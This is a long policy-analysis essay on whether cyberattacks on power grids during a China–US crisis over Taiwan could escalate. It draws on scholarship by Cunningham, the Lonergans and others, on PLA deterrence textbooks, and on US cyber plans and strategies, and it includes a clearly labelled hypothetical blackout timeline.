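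The effects of a cyberattack can spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian hackers released malware called NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage around the world, including to the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck. There is less evidence that such damage leads to retaliation. Seven governments blamed Russia months later, and the United States imposed sanctions on some individuals, but no government is known to have answered with force.

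Fischerkeller warns that during a crisis, a government is more likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act. He cites the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain prepared its navy for war, but the two governments agreed to an international inquiry. British leaders could see that Russia gained nothing by shooting at fishermen. If a blackout spread from a port to a city during a Taiwan crisis, Washington would find it harder to believe that Beijing had not meant to black out the city.

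### Confidence in nuclear deterrence

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. The more confident two governments are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel in fighting below that level. If Chinese leaders were sure that Washington would never use nuclear weapons in response to a blackout, they might order an attack on the American power grid that they would otherwise have avoided. American leaders might reason the same way about attacking Chinese power stations.

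An attacker's confidence that a conflict will stay limited makes the first attack more likely, but does not by itself turn that attack into a larger war. The attack will not escalate if this confidence is justified, but it could if the victim does not recognize the limit that the attacker is sure of. Healey and Jervis call optimism a potentially "self-denying prophecy", because leaders who believe that cyber conflict is stable may take the risks that destabilize it.

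The paradox also conflicts with Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. If a grid attack is sure to stay below the nuclear threshold, it cannot frighten an opponent by risking nuclear war. Talmadge (2021) told a congressional commission that nuclear weapons "cast a long shadow" even in peacetime and in crises short of war. If both governments believe this, they have less reason to treat a grid attack as safe.

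### A blackout hour by hour

Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* argues that, to be able to delay an American deployment, China has entered the civilian systems that American air power relies on. In the following hypothetical example, such an attack reaches a base with nuclear duties.

Chinese forces are gathering opposite Taiwan. An air base in the American northwest flies tankers that refuel planes crossing the Pacific and would also refuel nuclear bombers. Chinese hackers plan to shut down a nearby port and railway for three days. They have no orders to attack the base, but the base buys electricity from the same utility as the port and railway.

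| Time | What Beijing sees | What Washington sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Hackers report that they have opened breakers at two substations. | The port and railway stop. The utility suspects a fault. |
| Hour 1 | The hackers lose contact with the utility's network. News of a wide blackout looks like success. | The outage spreads across three counties. The base switches to generators and loses one of its links to nuclear commanders. |
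| Hour 3 | Leaders hear nothing about the base. Only an intelligence unit knows that it has been spying there for months. | Investigators find Chinese malware at the utility and a Chinese intruder in the base's scheduling system. |
| Hour 6 | Satellites show American bombers leaving their usual airfields, as if to strike China. | Commanders cannot rule out an attack on the nuclear force, so they disperse the bombers. |
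| Hour 9 | Leaders order mobile missiles out of their garrisons so that an American strike cannot destroy them. | Analysts see the missiles move and conclude that the blackout was the first step of a larger attack. |
| Hour 12 | Diplomats offer to end the attack if the American fleet turns back. | The offer reaches officials who are already debating whether to strike the missiles. |

In this scenario, a spreading outage, a misread intrusion and a shared base reinforce one another. Neither government wants a nuclear war, and each sees its own moves after the blackout as defensive. By hour 12, Washington is worried about its nuclear forces while Beijing is still bargaining over the fleet.

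The sequence is most likely to stop between hours 1 and 6. Militaries install generators and duplicate links so that a power cut does not disable a base. If the commander reports that the base can still carry out its nuclear mission, Washington has much less reason to move the bombers. The choice of a port and a railway also suggests that the attacker wants to delay ships. Even if Washington misreads nothing, it might deliberately retaliate for the attack on its homeland.

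### The case that cyber operations escalate little

States have been hacking one another since the 1980s, but according to Erica and Shawn Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), no cyberattack has led a state to respond with military force. The Lonergans made part of this argument earlier in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), when Erica Lonergan published as Erica Borghard. They attribute this restraint to four features of cyber operations.

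Several features of cyber operations can limit escalation. A victim that can keep an attack secret, or plausibly claim not to know who did it, can take its time and avoid the public pressure that follows a bombing. Cyber operations are also hard to prepare, so a government surprised by a crisis may not have access to the target it wants and cannot escalate whenever it likes. The damage is usually limited and temporary, which gives the victim little reason to respond with military force. Finally, a government may prefer to keep using its access to a network for spying, because an attack would probably reveal that access.

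The Lonergans also argue that the same features can help calm a crisis. A leader under pressure to respond can order a cyber operation that hurts nobody. They call this accommodative signaling in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022). In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump canceled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently. The cyberattack gave Trump a way to act, but his decision not to bomb may have done more to keep Iran calm.

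The Lonergans make an exception for attacks that seem to threaten an opponent's ability to fight, especially its nuclear command. They think the danger is greatest once a war has begun. The chapter on this exception, *Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future*, relies on hypothetical cases. It cautions against too much pessimism, because even these cases require an unlikely combination of events and the success of a difficult operation.

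### From peacetime to war

Most of the evidence for the Lonergans' theory comes from rivals that were not at war. Fischerkeller reviewed a widely used dataset of cyber disputes, compiled by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, and found none that scholars of international relations would call a crisis. Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have relieved pressure in peacetime, but point out that the major powers have also avoided fighting one another by any other means since 1991, so the restraint may come from the period rather than from the technology.

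An attack on the American homeland during a war over Taiwan would weaken some of the Lonergans' four reasons more than others. Secrecy would do little to prevent escalation, since nobody can hide a blackout and the culprit would be obvious. An attacker that had already spent years gaining access would need less preparation. If it expected to lose that access within days, the value of the access for spying might no longer restrain it.

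Of the reasons to expect that cyberattacks won't cause escalation, their limited damage is the most likely to hold in a war. If wartime cyberattacks cause only short, local outages, Washington can treat them as part of a war it is already fighting. Erica Lonergan wrote in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (2022) that the negligible role of cyberattacks early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine should have surprised nobody. But while the limit seen in peacetime should survive into a war if attackers were unable to do more damage, it may disappear when the stakes rise if they were choosing not to. An attack that delayed American forces could also fall within the Lonergans' exception, because it would affect warfighting.

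Their theory is therefore a good guide to intrusions and minor attacks before a war, and it gives good reason to doubt that malware alone will start one. It is much less reassuring about a long blackout in the United States while Chinese and American forces are fighting.

### Proposed restraints

Axelrod (2022), in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, recommends that governments build cyber weapons they can turn off, keep them under central control, and declare that they have done so. Governments would also need to be able to stop allies, proxies and patriotic hackers from continuing the fight. Max Smeets and Herbert Lin have argued that a victim has more reason to comply with a demand if it knows that service will be restored.

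Fischerkeller thinks reversible attacks are a mistake in a crisis. Following Schelling, he argues that the advantage goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid disaster. If an attacker can easily undo an attack, the opponent has reason to think the attacker may back down. He thinks Beijing would be especially likely to see a reversible American attack as a sign of weakness, because many Chinese leaders believe the United States is in decline.

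Both arguments assume that the attacker controls the outcome, which is doubtful for a power grid. Even after hackers stop sending commands, utility workers have to restart the system. An attacker can more easily promise to reverse the jamming of a satellite signal or the blocking of a website.

Axelrod also recommends keeping some responses private so that the other side can back down without humiliation. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor under construction in Syria, and the Syrian government chose not to acknowledge the attack. A government cannot stay silent in this way after a blackout that millions of people notice.

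A hotline could help at hour 3 of the invented blackout by letting Beijing say that it had not meant to affect the base. In 2008 the two defense ministries agreed to set one up. In 2017 the top American military officer was still asking for a line that would work around the clock in a crisis, and China had apparently cut off the existing one twice in protest at American actions. Buchanan and Cunningham found in 2020 that the two countries had no crisis channel specifically for cyberspace. Even if a hotline worked, Washington would have to decide whether to believe what Beijing said.

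In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Chinese and American ones, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not conduct cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. It is unclear whether the norm covers an intruder who has gained access but damaged nothing, and the reference to international law leaves room for wartime attacks on infrastructure that counts as a military target. Governments agree that the laws of war apply to cyber operations, but Fischerkeller notes that they have not agreed on how.

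A narrower agreement could put nuclear command off limits. Both governments have an interest in this, since neither wants the other to panic about its deterrent. But neither could verify that the other's hackers were staying out, and each would give up useful intelligence. Entanglement adds another difficulty, because each government would have to tell the other which satellites, telephone lines and power stations its nuclear forces use so that the other could avoid them, and the other could also use that list to choose targets.

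Each state could exercise some restraint without an agreement. Acton suggests that each could limit its riskiest cyber operations, for example by requiring senior approval before its hackers enter a network that might serve nuclear forces. Each could also make its nuclear bases less dependent on the civilian grid. In the invented example, enough generator fuel and a second working link might do more to prevent escalation than a promise from Beijing.

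## Chinese military writings and decisions

How much restraint Beijing is likely to show depends partly on why it wanted these weapons. Much of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Fiona Cunningham, who did more than a year of fieldwork in China, analyzed hundreds of Chinese documents and interviewed over 50 Chinese experts. *Strategic Substitution* (Cunningham 2022) traces China's interest in using cyberattacks for coercive leverage to 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) covers this history at greater length.

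Cunningham starts from what she calls the limited war dilemma, in which a nuclear-armed state wants to coerce a nuclear-armed rival without setting off a nuclear war. Russia and Pakistan deal with this by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Since the Cold War, the United States has relied on conventional forces strong enough to threaten outright victory. China instead practices strategic substitution, which means it threatens to escalate a war with cyberattacks, precise conventional missiles and attacks on satellites, and keeps its nuclear weapons for retaliation.

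The opponent then has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a talk at UCLA, Cunningham illustrated the idea with a photograph of an accidental blackout in Manhattan. If China caused a similar blackout during a war over Taiwan, a nuclear response would be the step that both sides most want to avoid, and China is betting that an American president would not take it.

The bet overlooks that Washington could ignore the nuclear question and keep fighting with conventional forces, or black out a Chinese city in return. Cunningham concedes that attacks of this kind, unlike a decisive conventional victory, leave the opponent able to keep fighting. She also points out that no serious crisis has tested the approach.

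### The search after Belgrade

China acquired its conventional missiles first, partly by luck. In the 1980s its arms makers developed short-range missiles to sell in the Middle East, but the United States pressed China not to export them. China's missile force then had only nuclear weapons, and its officers feared they would have nothing to do in the small wars that Chinese leaders expected, so they offered to take the missiles.

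In 1995 the United States gave a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, and China fired some of these missiles into the waters around the island. The crisis convinced Chinese leaders that a war over Taiwan would probably involve the United States. That December they decided to build a larger and more accurate conventional missile force.

The embassy bombing happened during NATO's air war over Kosovo. Washington called it an accident, but many Chinese leaders still think it was deliberate. Jiang Zemin, then China's top leader, summoned the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body. Cunningham told The Wire China that Jiang said he was "shocked and indignant", said the Chinese people "cannot be bullied", and ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to find ways to strengthen the country's defenses.

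Cunningham calls it a leverage deficit when a crisis shows leaders that, if the dispute flares up again, they will have to make humiliating concessions or fight a war they would probably lose. They then look urgently for something to threaten the opponent with. Without such a crisis, they continue the modernization they had already planned.

Cunningham describes Jiang's search in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*. Zhang Wannian, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, passed on Jiang's instructions. Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, said China's forces needed a way to beat a stronger opponent. Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and drew up recommendations, which eventually reached Jiang for approval. Jiang had no strong view at the start about which weapons to buy, so the officers and scientists below him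 largely shaped the choice.

Senior Chinese figures had already ruled out relying on either threats of nuclear first use or conventional forces. Zhu Guangya, who had overseen the design of China's nuclear weapons, doubted that threatening to use them first would work against an opponent that could reply in kind. Zhang warned that the PLA's conventional forces were weak and its budget tight. Catching up with the United States would take decades even if everything went well.

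Cyberattacks looked faster and more believable. The officers studying Kosovo had noticed Serbian militias defacing NATO web pages, which did little harm but showed that a weak side could quickly make trouble for a strong one with few resources. Because a cyberattack is far less destructive than a nuclear weapon, an opponent can more easily imagine China carrying one out. In the earlier inequality, the PLA accepted a smaller D (the damage threatened) in return for a larger q (the chance that Beijing would carry out the threat).

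The same search led to anti-satellite weapons. Cunningham infers from Jiang's speeches that China decided between late 2000 and late 2002 to develop them. In 2002 Jiang told the Central Military Commission that China would now rely on multiple means of strategic deterrence. In 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old weather satellite.

Cunningham examines the years before each crisis to test whether the crises caused these choices or China would have bought the weapons anyway. Chinese officers had been studying "computer virus weapons" since the 1991 Gulf War, yet the PLA did not pursue them as a means of coercion until after Belgrade, so the availability of the technology cannot explain the timing. She also compares each weapon with another that could have done similar damage but that China did not adopt for this purpose. Bombers, for example, could have carried conventional weapons much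 as missiles did, but in January 1996 Liu Huaqing, another vice-chairman of the commission, recognized how backward China's bombers were.

The timing is persuasive evidence for cyberattacks, but it comes from only two crises, and each was also a display of American military power. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the Pentagon under President Biden, told the podcast ChinaTalk that some other incident would probably have had a similar effect. In *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, a review of Cunningham's book, Kania (2025) adds that military thinkers of the period widely expected information technology to transform war. Chinese officers who shared that belief may have wanted these weapons whatever happened in Belgrade.

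### What makes a weapon a substitute

In Cunningham's theory, a weapon can substitute for nuclear threats if it meets three criteria. It must threaten an opponent's society, armed forces or allies with large-scale damage that is hard to defend against. Its use must cross an important threshold in a limited war. It must also share technology with nuclear forces, so that using it creates a risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The table shows how the three kinds of weapon China chose could meet these criteria.

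| Weapon | Damage that is hard to prevent | Threshold crossed | Link to nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Loss of power, transport or communications | First attack on the opponent's homeland | Nuclear forces need information networks |
| Attack on satellites | Loss of communications and reconnaissance | First fighting in space | Satellites can warn of missile attacks and carry nuclear communications |
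| Conventional missiles | Destruction of bases and ships | First attack on an ally's territory | Some of the missiles can carry nuclear warheads |

Artificial intelligence does not qualify because it is a general-purpose technology, though it could change how well all the other weapons work. Armed drones did not qualify in the past because they had less range than missiles and were easier to stop. Cunningham thinks they have come closer to qualifying since Ukraine used dozens of cheap drones to attack Russia's nuclear bombers.

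The third criterion relies on the danger of entanglement, which is useful to a state that wants leverage. The danger gives a conventional threat some of the force of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" without anyone having to threaten nuclear use, though China runs the same risk.

A state chooses separately how much of that risk to run. Cunningham distinguishes a brinkmanship posture, which raises the danger of escalation, from calibrated escalation, which tries to control it. A posture covers the targets, the amount of force, who may give the order and what the opponent learns in advance. In *Maximizing leverage*, her 2018 doctoral thesis, Cunningham argued that a state chooses between postures by estimating how much damage it would suffer from retaliation if it carried out its threat. By then China had changed its cyber posture, as its leaders came to fear retaliation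 more.

### The no-first-use pledge

China promised not to use nuclear weapons first in the statement that accompanied its first nuclear test in 1964, and it still keeps that pledge. Mao Zedong and other leaders held that China needed conventional weapons for conventional wars and nuclear weapons to deter nuclear attack, and the pledge turned this view into policy. The party's leaders later made the policy the missile force's strategy, and generals have no authority to change it.

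In the early 2000s, Chinese officers argued intensely about adding conditions to China's no-first-use policy. Leaked teaching materials from the missile force discussed lowering the nuclear threshold and sending nuclear signals to an opponent. Cunningham found no plan in them for using a nuclear weapon if the opponent ignored the signals. In a dissertation, however, one missile officer considered what a first-use campaign would look like and suggested exploding a nuclear weapon in space if a war over Taiwan was going badly. China later developed non-nuclear ways of attacking satellites.

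Horowitz objected on ChinaTalk that the leaders who can change the no-first-use pledge would also be running the war, and that Xi Jinping might drop it if he thought the regime's survival was at stake. Cunningham replied that a missile force that had never planned or trained for first use would have to improvise, which is possible but would be a big departure. Her answer is strongest for the period her documents cover, and she acknowledges a lack of good evidence on nuclear doctrine from the last two decades.

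Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land, raises a different problem for China's no-first-use pledge. If the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. Between 2014 and 2016, Cunningham heard some Chinese experts begin to question whether launch on warning would break the pledge. Other scholars have found evidence that China's missile force now practices it.

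### What senior officers study

China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the *Science of Military Strategy* as a core text for senior PLA officers on planning and conducting wars. The deterrence chapter of the August 2020 edition, the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), lists two functions of deterrence, stopping an opponent from doing something and forcing it to do something. The Chinese term therefore includes what Schelling called compellence, and an American who reads "deterrence" in a translation may take it to mean something more defensive than a Chinese officer would.

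The university maintains that China, unlike the United States, uses deterrence only in self-defense. But it defines self-defense broadly enough to include military action in response to a challenge to national unity. Under that definition, a step by Taiwan towards independence could justify military action even if nobody had fired a shot.

Chinese military authors began writing about "integrated strategic deterrence" around 2001, according to OTH Journal's *21st century strategic deterrence beyond nuclear* (2018). The concept combines diplomatic, economic and scientific strength with space and cyber capabilities instead of relying on nuclear weapons alone. The date fits Cunningham's account of a search that began in 1999. By 2020 the university was teaching officers to combine nuclear, conventional, space and information deterrence with "people's war", the mobilization of the whole population.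 It considered nuclear threats less credible than before because the weapons are so destructive and the other side can retaliate.

The university's account of information deterrence comes closest to describing a threat against infrastructure. The university says a modern country runs its electricity, finance, transport, industry and medical care on information networks, so a large attack could cause economic chaos and social unrest. It adds that victims may struggle to tell who attacked them, and that effects spread easily because the networks are connected. It presents both as features of this kind of deterrence and does not dwell on how they could hinder an attacker that wants to bargain or limit retaliation.

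The university then sets out eight methods:

1. creating an atmosphere of imminent war
2. displaying advanced weapons
3. holding exercises
4. redeploying forces
5. raising combat readiness
6. carrying out information attacks
7. restricting the opponent's movements, for example by closing off areas of sea
8. launching a small warning strike

The list runs roughly from the mildest method to the most violent, but it is not a strict sequence, because commanders can combine the methods or use them singly.

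The sixth method includes jamming satellites and radars and replacing the opponent's television programs. If circumstances require it, cyber forces also attack the networks of what the Chinese text calls war-potential targets, which would include the industries and services that sustain a war effort. The published English translation renders this phrase as "potential targets of the enemy," which omits the reference to war potential. The university wants the warning strike, by contrast, to hit isolated military or political targets whose destruction would not harm civilians.

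A Chinese officer trained on this textbook chapter could therefore regard a cyberattack on an American utility as a deterrent signal, milder than a single missile fired at a remote radar. Americans who lost power might well consider the cyberattack more severe. This is the kind of mismatch over thresholds that leads to inadvertent escalation.

The university also advises officers facing a "strong enemy" to choose means that exploit the weak links in the enemy's strategic system and the sensitive parts of its decision-making. Singleton (2024), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee that PLA planners prefer to target such "vital points" rather than heavily defended military networks. Singleton quotes a passage that describes disrupting the networks of infrastructure facilities as "pivotal to gaining a strategic advantage".

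Much of the chapter concerns controlling the pressure. Commanders should assess the effect of each step promptly, adjust its intensity and leave themselves room to maneuver. They should tell the opponent what China will not tolerate and what it will offer if the opponent changes course. If deterrence fails, they must be ready to switch to combat at once, but must not rush into it.

These instructions are sensible, but they depend on commanders being able to find out what their actions have done. In the previous section's hypothetical blackout, Beijing knew nothing about the air base for hours. The university acknowledges that deterrence is unlikely to work on leaders who will fight whatever the consequences, but it says much less about an opponent that misunderstands. Kania worries that Chinese leaders seem confident they can control escalation.

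### Second thoughts

China had few computers in the 1990s, so it had little to fear from hackers. By about 2010 its economy, society and armed forces all depended on networks, and its leaders realized that if they launched cyberattacks they would be, in Cunningham's phrase, "throwing stones from a glass house", because China was now vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Chinese leaders also worried about their own cyber forces. After 1999, almost every important part of the PLA had moved into hacking, with little coordination. The leaders keep decisions about their other strategic weapons to themselves, but lower-level commanders had in practice gained considerable freedom over cyber operations. China could therefore have suffered retaliation for an attack its leaders had never approved.

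From about 2012 the PLA held meetings to review its cyber doctrine. Participants complained that everyone was acting independently and warned that careless operations would harm the national interest, but they still wanted to keep the leverage that cyber operations provided. Xi pressed for reorganization around 2014, and at the end of 2015 China put its scattered cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. It dissolved that force in 2024, and a separate Cyberspace Force is now responsible for cyber operations. Cunningham reads these changes as a move from brinkmanship to calibrated escalation.

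The reorganization also makes it harder to judge whether American pressure deterred Chinese commercial hacking. The PLA's hacking of companies fell at around the time the United States indicted several PLA officers for stealing commercial secrets in 2014. But the main declines coincided with Chinese meetings on military reform, and Cunningham thinks the Obama administration was "pushing on an open door". Hackers outside the PLA also took over some of the commercial spying.

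Chinese analysts have since studied Russia's disappointing cyberattacks in Ukraine to judge whether cyberattacks are a poor tool for coercion. The comparison is limited because Russia was already invading and could hit a power station with a missile, while Beijing might hope to influence Washington before any fighting began. American countermeasures may worry China more than Russia's results do. The United States is spreading its military satellite capabilities across a larger number of smaller, cheaper satellites, so destroying a few would achieve less than it once did.

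Cunningham does not think these setbacks make the original choice a mistake. The weapons gave China a way to threaten the United States when its conventional forces posed little danger, and those forces have improved greatly since. She also sees some value in uncertainty about what a cyberattack would do. An American president cannot know whether one would be "a total fizzle and a flop" or very bad, which could encourage caution, though a president who cares enough about Taiwan might gamble that the attack would fail.

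China could continue with strategic substitution, move to nuclear first use, or build conventional forces strong enough to win outright. Kania notes that China can pursue more than one of these at once, and thinks it is already improving all three kinds of force. The growth in China's nuclear arsenal does not fit easily with a theory in which other weapons replace nuclear threats. Cunningham has found little evidence that China is turning to first use, and attributes the faster build-up mainly to changes in who influences nuclear strategy inside China.

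### What Beijing says in public

The Chinese government does not officially acknowledge having offensive cyber or counterspace weapons. A 2015 white paper mentioned China's cyber defenses for the first time but did not mention offensive capabilities.

Beijing denies the intrusions into American infrastructure and accuses the United States of doing the same to China. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called the Volt Typhoon story an American fabrication. In April 2025 police in the northeastern city of Harbin named three people they described as agents of the US National Security Agency and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games and attacking energy, transport, water and communications systems in the surrounding province. Outsiders can check little of the evidence for either country's accusations because much of it is secret.

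Public denial fits poorly with the university's advice to make threats clear to the opponent. A private message could still make the threat clear, and Chinese officials reportedly told surprised American counterparts that the intrusions were a response to US support for Taiwan. Kania notes that public accounts still leave it unclear whether Beijing meant to punish, coerce or deter. China would want a different American response in each case.

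### Bargaining or preparing to fight

Singleton reads the intrusions mainly as preparation for war. On this view, China enters American networks in peacetime so that it can slow the mobilization of US forces and cause disarray when fighting starts. Frightening Washington beforehand would be a secondary benefit. Some of the Chinese texts behind this argument are old and quoted second-hand. One passage, about sapping the enemy's morale, comes from an American study published in 2002.

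China's missile doctrine offers better support. Cunningham found that as the missiles became more accurate, the targets in the doctrine narrowed from infrastructure and the economy to radars, airfields, missile defenses and ships. The PLA may have listed cities' power stations partly because it could not reliably hit anything smaller. If cyber forces develop the same way, their planners may come to care more about disrupting the railway that serves a particular base than about frightening the public. But railways and ports are also civilian infrastructure, so the list of targets would not show which of these purposes the planners had.

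China has never publicly shown that it can disrupt another country's infrastructure, and this restraint can also support either reading. Cunningham finds it puzzling for a state that wants leverage, because a demonstration would make the threat more convincing. Horowitz finds it less puzzling because he thinks the discovery of the intrusions was demonstration enough, and that a state has good reason not to use access it could lose.

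Cunningham argues that China sought the weapons primarily for leverage while also planning to fight with them. The evidence for this is good for the years around 1999, when leaders asked for leverage and officers proposed cyberattacks in reply, but weaker for what Chinese hackers are doing now. China's National Defense University tells officers to integrate deterrence with preparation for combat, so many of them may see no need to choose between them.

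Texts like these can mislead. A textbook teaches officers how to think about war, but it is not a war plan. Officers may promote the weapons that their own branch controls, as the missile force did when it needed a new role. And a state that wants to deter has to tell its opponent something about its capabilities, so some writing that looks like internal debate may also be a message to Washington. Cunningham tries to correct for these problems by comparing different kinds of document, including chronologies of leaders' lives, speeches, memoirs and teaching materials, and by checking whether China bought and organized its weapons as the texts would suggest. She accepts that she cannot see the actual war plans or know what leaders were thinking when they made their choices.

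The best-documented decisions are also more than twenty years old. Jiang approved them when the PLA was much weaker, and Xi would now have to decide whether to order an attack. He might reject the doctrine's recommendations because he feared retaliation against China's own networks, or go beyond them if a war over Taiwan were going badly.

China's decisions would depend heavily on how its leaders judge American resolve. Cunningham finds that they expect Taiwan to matter more to China than to the United States. She finds them less sure how much Washington would care about its reputation with other allies, and thinks they might underestimate this concern. She also thinks a threat to American infrastructure might make Washington more cautious before a war or early in a crisis, but an attack during a war would be less likely to do so because the United States would already be committed to fighting.

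## American strategies, statements and plans

Chinese leaders can study Washington's public threats and press reports about its secret plans to judge American resolve. The press reports are more specific, but they rely heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted a rival to read the reports.

### Plans against Iran, Russia and China

The best-known plan is Nitro Zeus, which David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti described in The New York Times in February 2016. If talks over Iran's nuclear program had failed and war had followed, American hackers would have disabled Iran's air defenses, its communications and important parts of its power grid. Thousands of military and intelligence staff worked on the plan, and hackers placed implants in Iranian networks in advance. The planners wanted to give President Obama an option short of full-scale war. The government shelved the plan after Iran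 signed a nuclear agreement in 2015.

These preparations looked much like the pre-positioning that Washington now accuses China of. As far as the public knows, American officials never told Tehran about the implants, so Nitro Zeus could do little to deter a war, though it could help the United States win one.

In June 2019 Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in The New York Times that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's power grid. Unnamed officials described this as partly a warning and partly a preparation for war. A few days earlier John Bolton, the national security adviser, had said publicly that the United States was widening its cyber operations so that Russia and others would know they would face consequences. Officials at the National Security Council told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about the article, from which Russia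 would learn that the access existed but not where it was. This suggests they did not mind Moscow reading it.

President Trump then made the threat less clear by calling the article false and "a virtual act of treason". According to the same article, officials had hesitated to brief Trump in detail because he might cancel the operation or mention it to foreign officials. Russian leaders could not tell whether the president supported the threat or even knew about it. Russian hackers later broke into several American government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The break-ins were spying rather than sabotage, so they show only that the malware did not deter spying.

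The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to map Chinese power grids and utilities. Mapping a network is only an early step toward being able to disable it, and the attempt to buy such tools suggests that the Pentagon found its maps inadequate. The report also gave some support to Beijing's existing complaint that the United States targets Chinese infrastructure.

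Such maps would be useful because China is hard to break into, according to Ferren in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*. Ferren, who helped write the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy, cites China's filtering of cross-border internet traffic, its strict security laws and its growing use of Chinese-made technology. Each operation needs its own intelligence and tools, so the United States cannot stockpile "cyber missiles" to fire at any Chinese target.

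### Threats to retaliate

Since at least 2011, American policy has allowed a military response to a cyberattack. In that year's International Strategy for Cyberspace, the Obama administration reserved the right to use "all necessary means", including military ones.

Under the first Trump administration, the Pentagon wrote in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States or its allies. The Pentagon did not limit these to attacks by missile or bomb, so the wording could cover a cyberattack that caused enough damage.

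The Biden administration dropped this list in its 2022 review. The review called deterring nuclear attack the fundamental role of American nuclear weapons, but said they also helped to deter a narrow range of other attacks with very serious consequences. It therefore did not rule out a nuclear response to an attack on infrastructure.

A threat to use nuclear weapons over a three-day port closure is hard to believe. In the earlier calculation, though, a threat of nuclear war needed only slightly more than a 1 in 100 chance of being carried out to deter an attack. The vague wording could therefore discourage an attack that might kill thousands of people. It probably does little to deter the smaller disruptions that would be most useful for delaying American ships, because Beijing can assume they wouldn't lead to a nuclear response.

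### Defending forward

In 2018 the Pentagon also changed its peacetime cyber operations by adopting a policy of "defending forward", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) described as disrupting malicious cyber actors before they reach American networks. The policy shares much with cyber persistence theory. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018) reports that officials called for more cyber activity in both peace and war but admitted they had trouble recruiting and keeping skilled people.

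Much of this work is closer to denial than to punishment. In some operations, American teams visit allied countries to search their networks for intruders, with the host government's permission. The teams often publish the malware they find so that defenders elsewhere can look for it. They carried out more than two dozen such missions in 2025, according to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). Rudd heads both Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, and the National Security Agency.

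Before his confirmation, Rudd told senators that removing intruders also makes an opponent's leaders less confident that their cyber weapons will work when needed. The effect could be large. In the earlier example of a single foothold, raising the monthly chance of discovery from 10 to 20 percent would cut the foothold's chance of lasting a year from 28 to about 7 percent. But intruders would replace some of the access they lost, and Beijing would become less confident only if it noticed the losses.

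Cyber Command does not have enough people for all its missions. Rudd told the Senate that its forces met their readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply" (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026). In a war over Taiwan, the hackers who search for Chinese intruders might also have to attack Chinese radars and protect the Pentagon's own networks.

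### The 2026 strategies

On March 6, 2026, the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. Under the first of the strategy's six policy areas, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the White House promises to use both defensive and offensive cyber operations, create "real risk" for adversaries who seek to harm the United States, and punish those who do. Elsewhere it says it will not confine its responses to "the 'cyber' realm". It also promises to protect infrastructure, restore service quickly after an attack and stop using adversaries' technology.

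The White House criticizes earlier governments for "ambiguous strategies", but its own text does not name China or specify a response to any particular act. The text cites recent operations as proof of resolve, including the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither Iran nor Venezuela could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so Beijing learns little from these operations about how Washington would treat China.

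The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) says that each of the strategy's six policy areas mirrors earlier government policy, and that the promised action plan did not appear with the strategy. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* welcomes the aggressive tone but calls the document "more a statement of goals than a strategy" because it does not match resources to its aims.

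Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, explained the reasoning at a conference later that month. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026), he said adversaries would not consider holding American infrastructure at risk by physical means because they know the response "would be rather dramatic". The White House wants them to think the same way about hacking.

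States routinely hold one another's infrastructure at risk by physical means. American missiles can reach Chinese power stations, and neither government treats the mere existence of the other's missiles as an attack. Cairncross seems to have in mind something closer to sabotage, as if foreign soldiers had hidden explosives inside a waterworks. Pre-positioned access requires a trespass, whereas a missile stays on its owner's territory until someone fires it.

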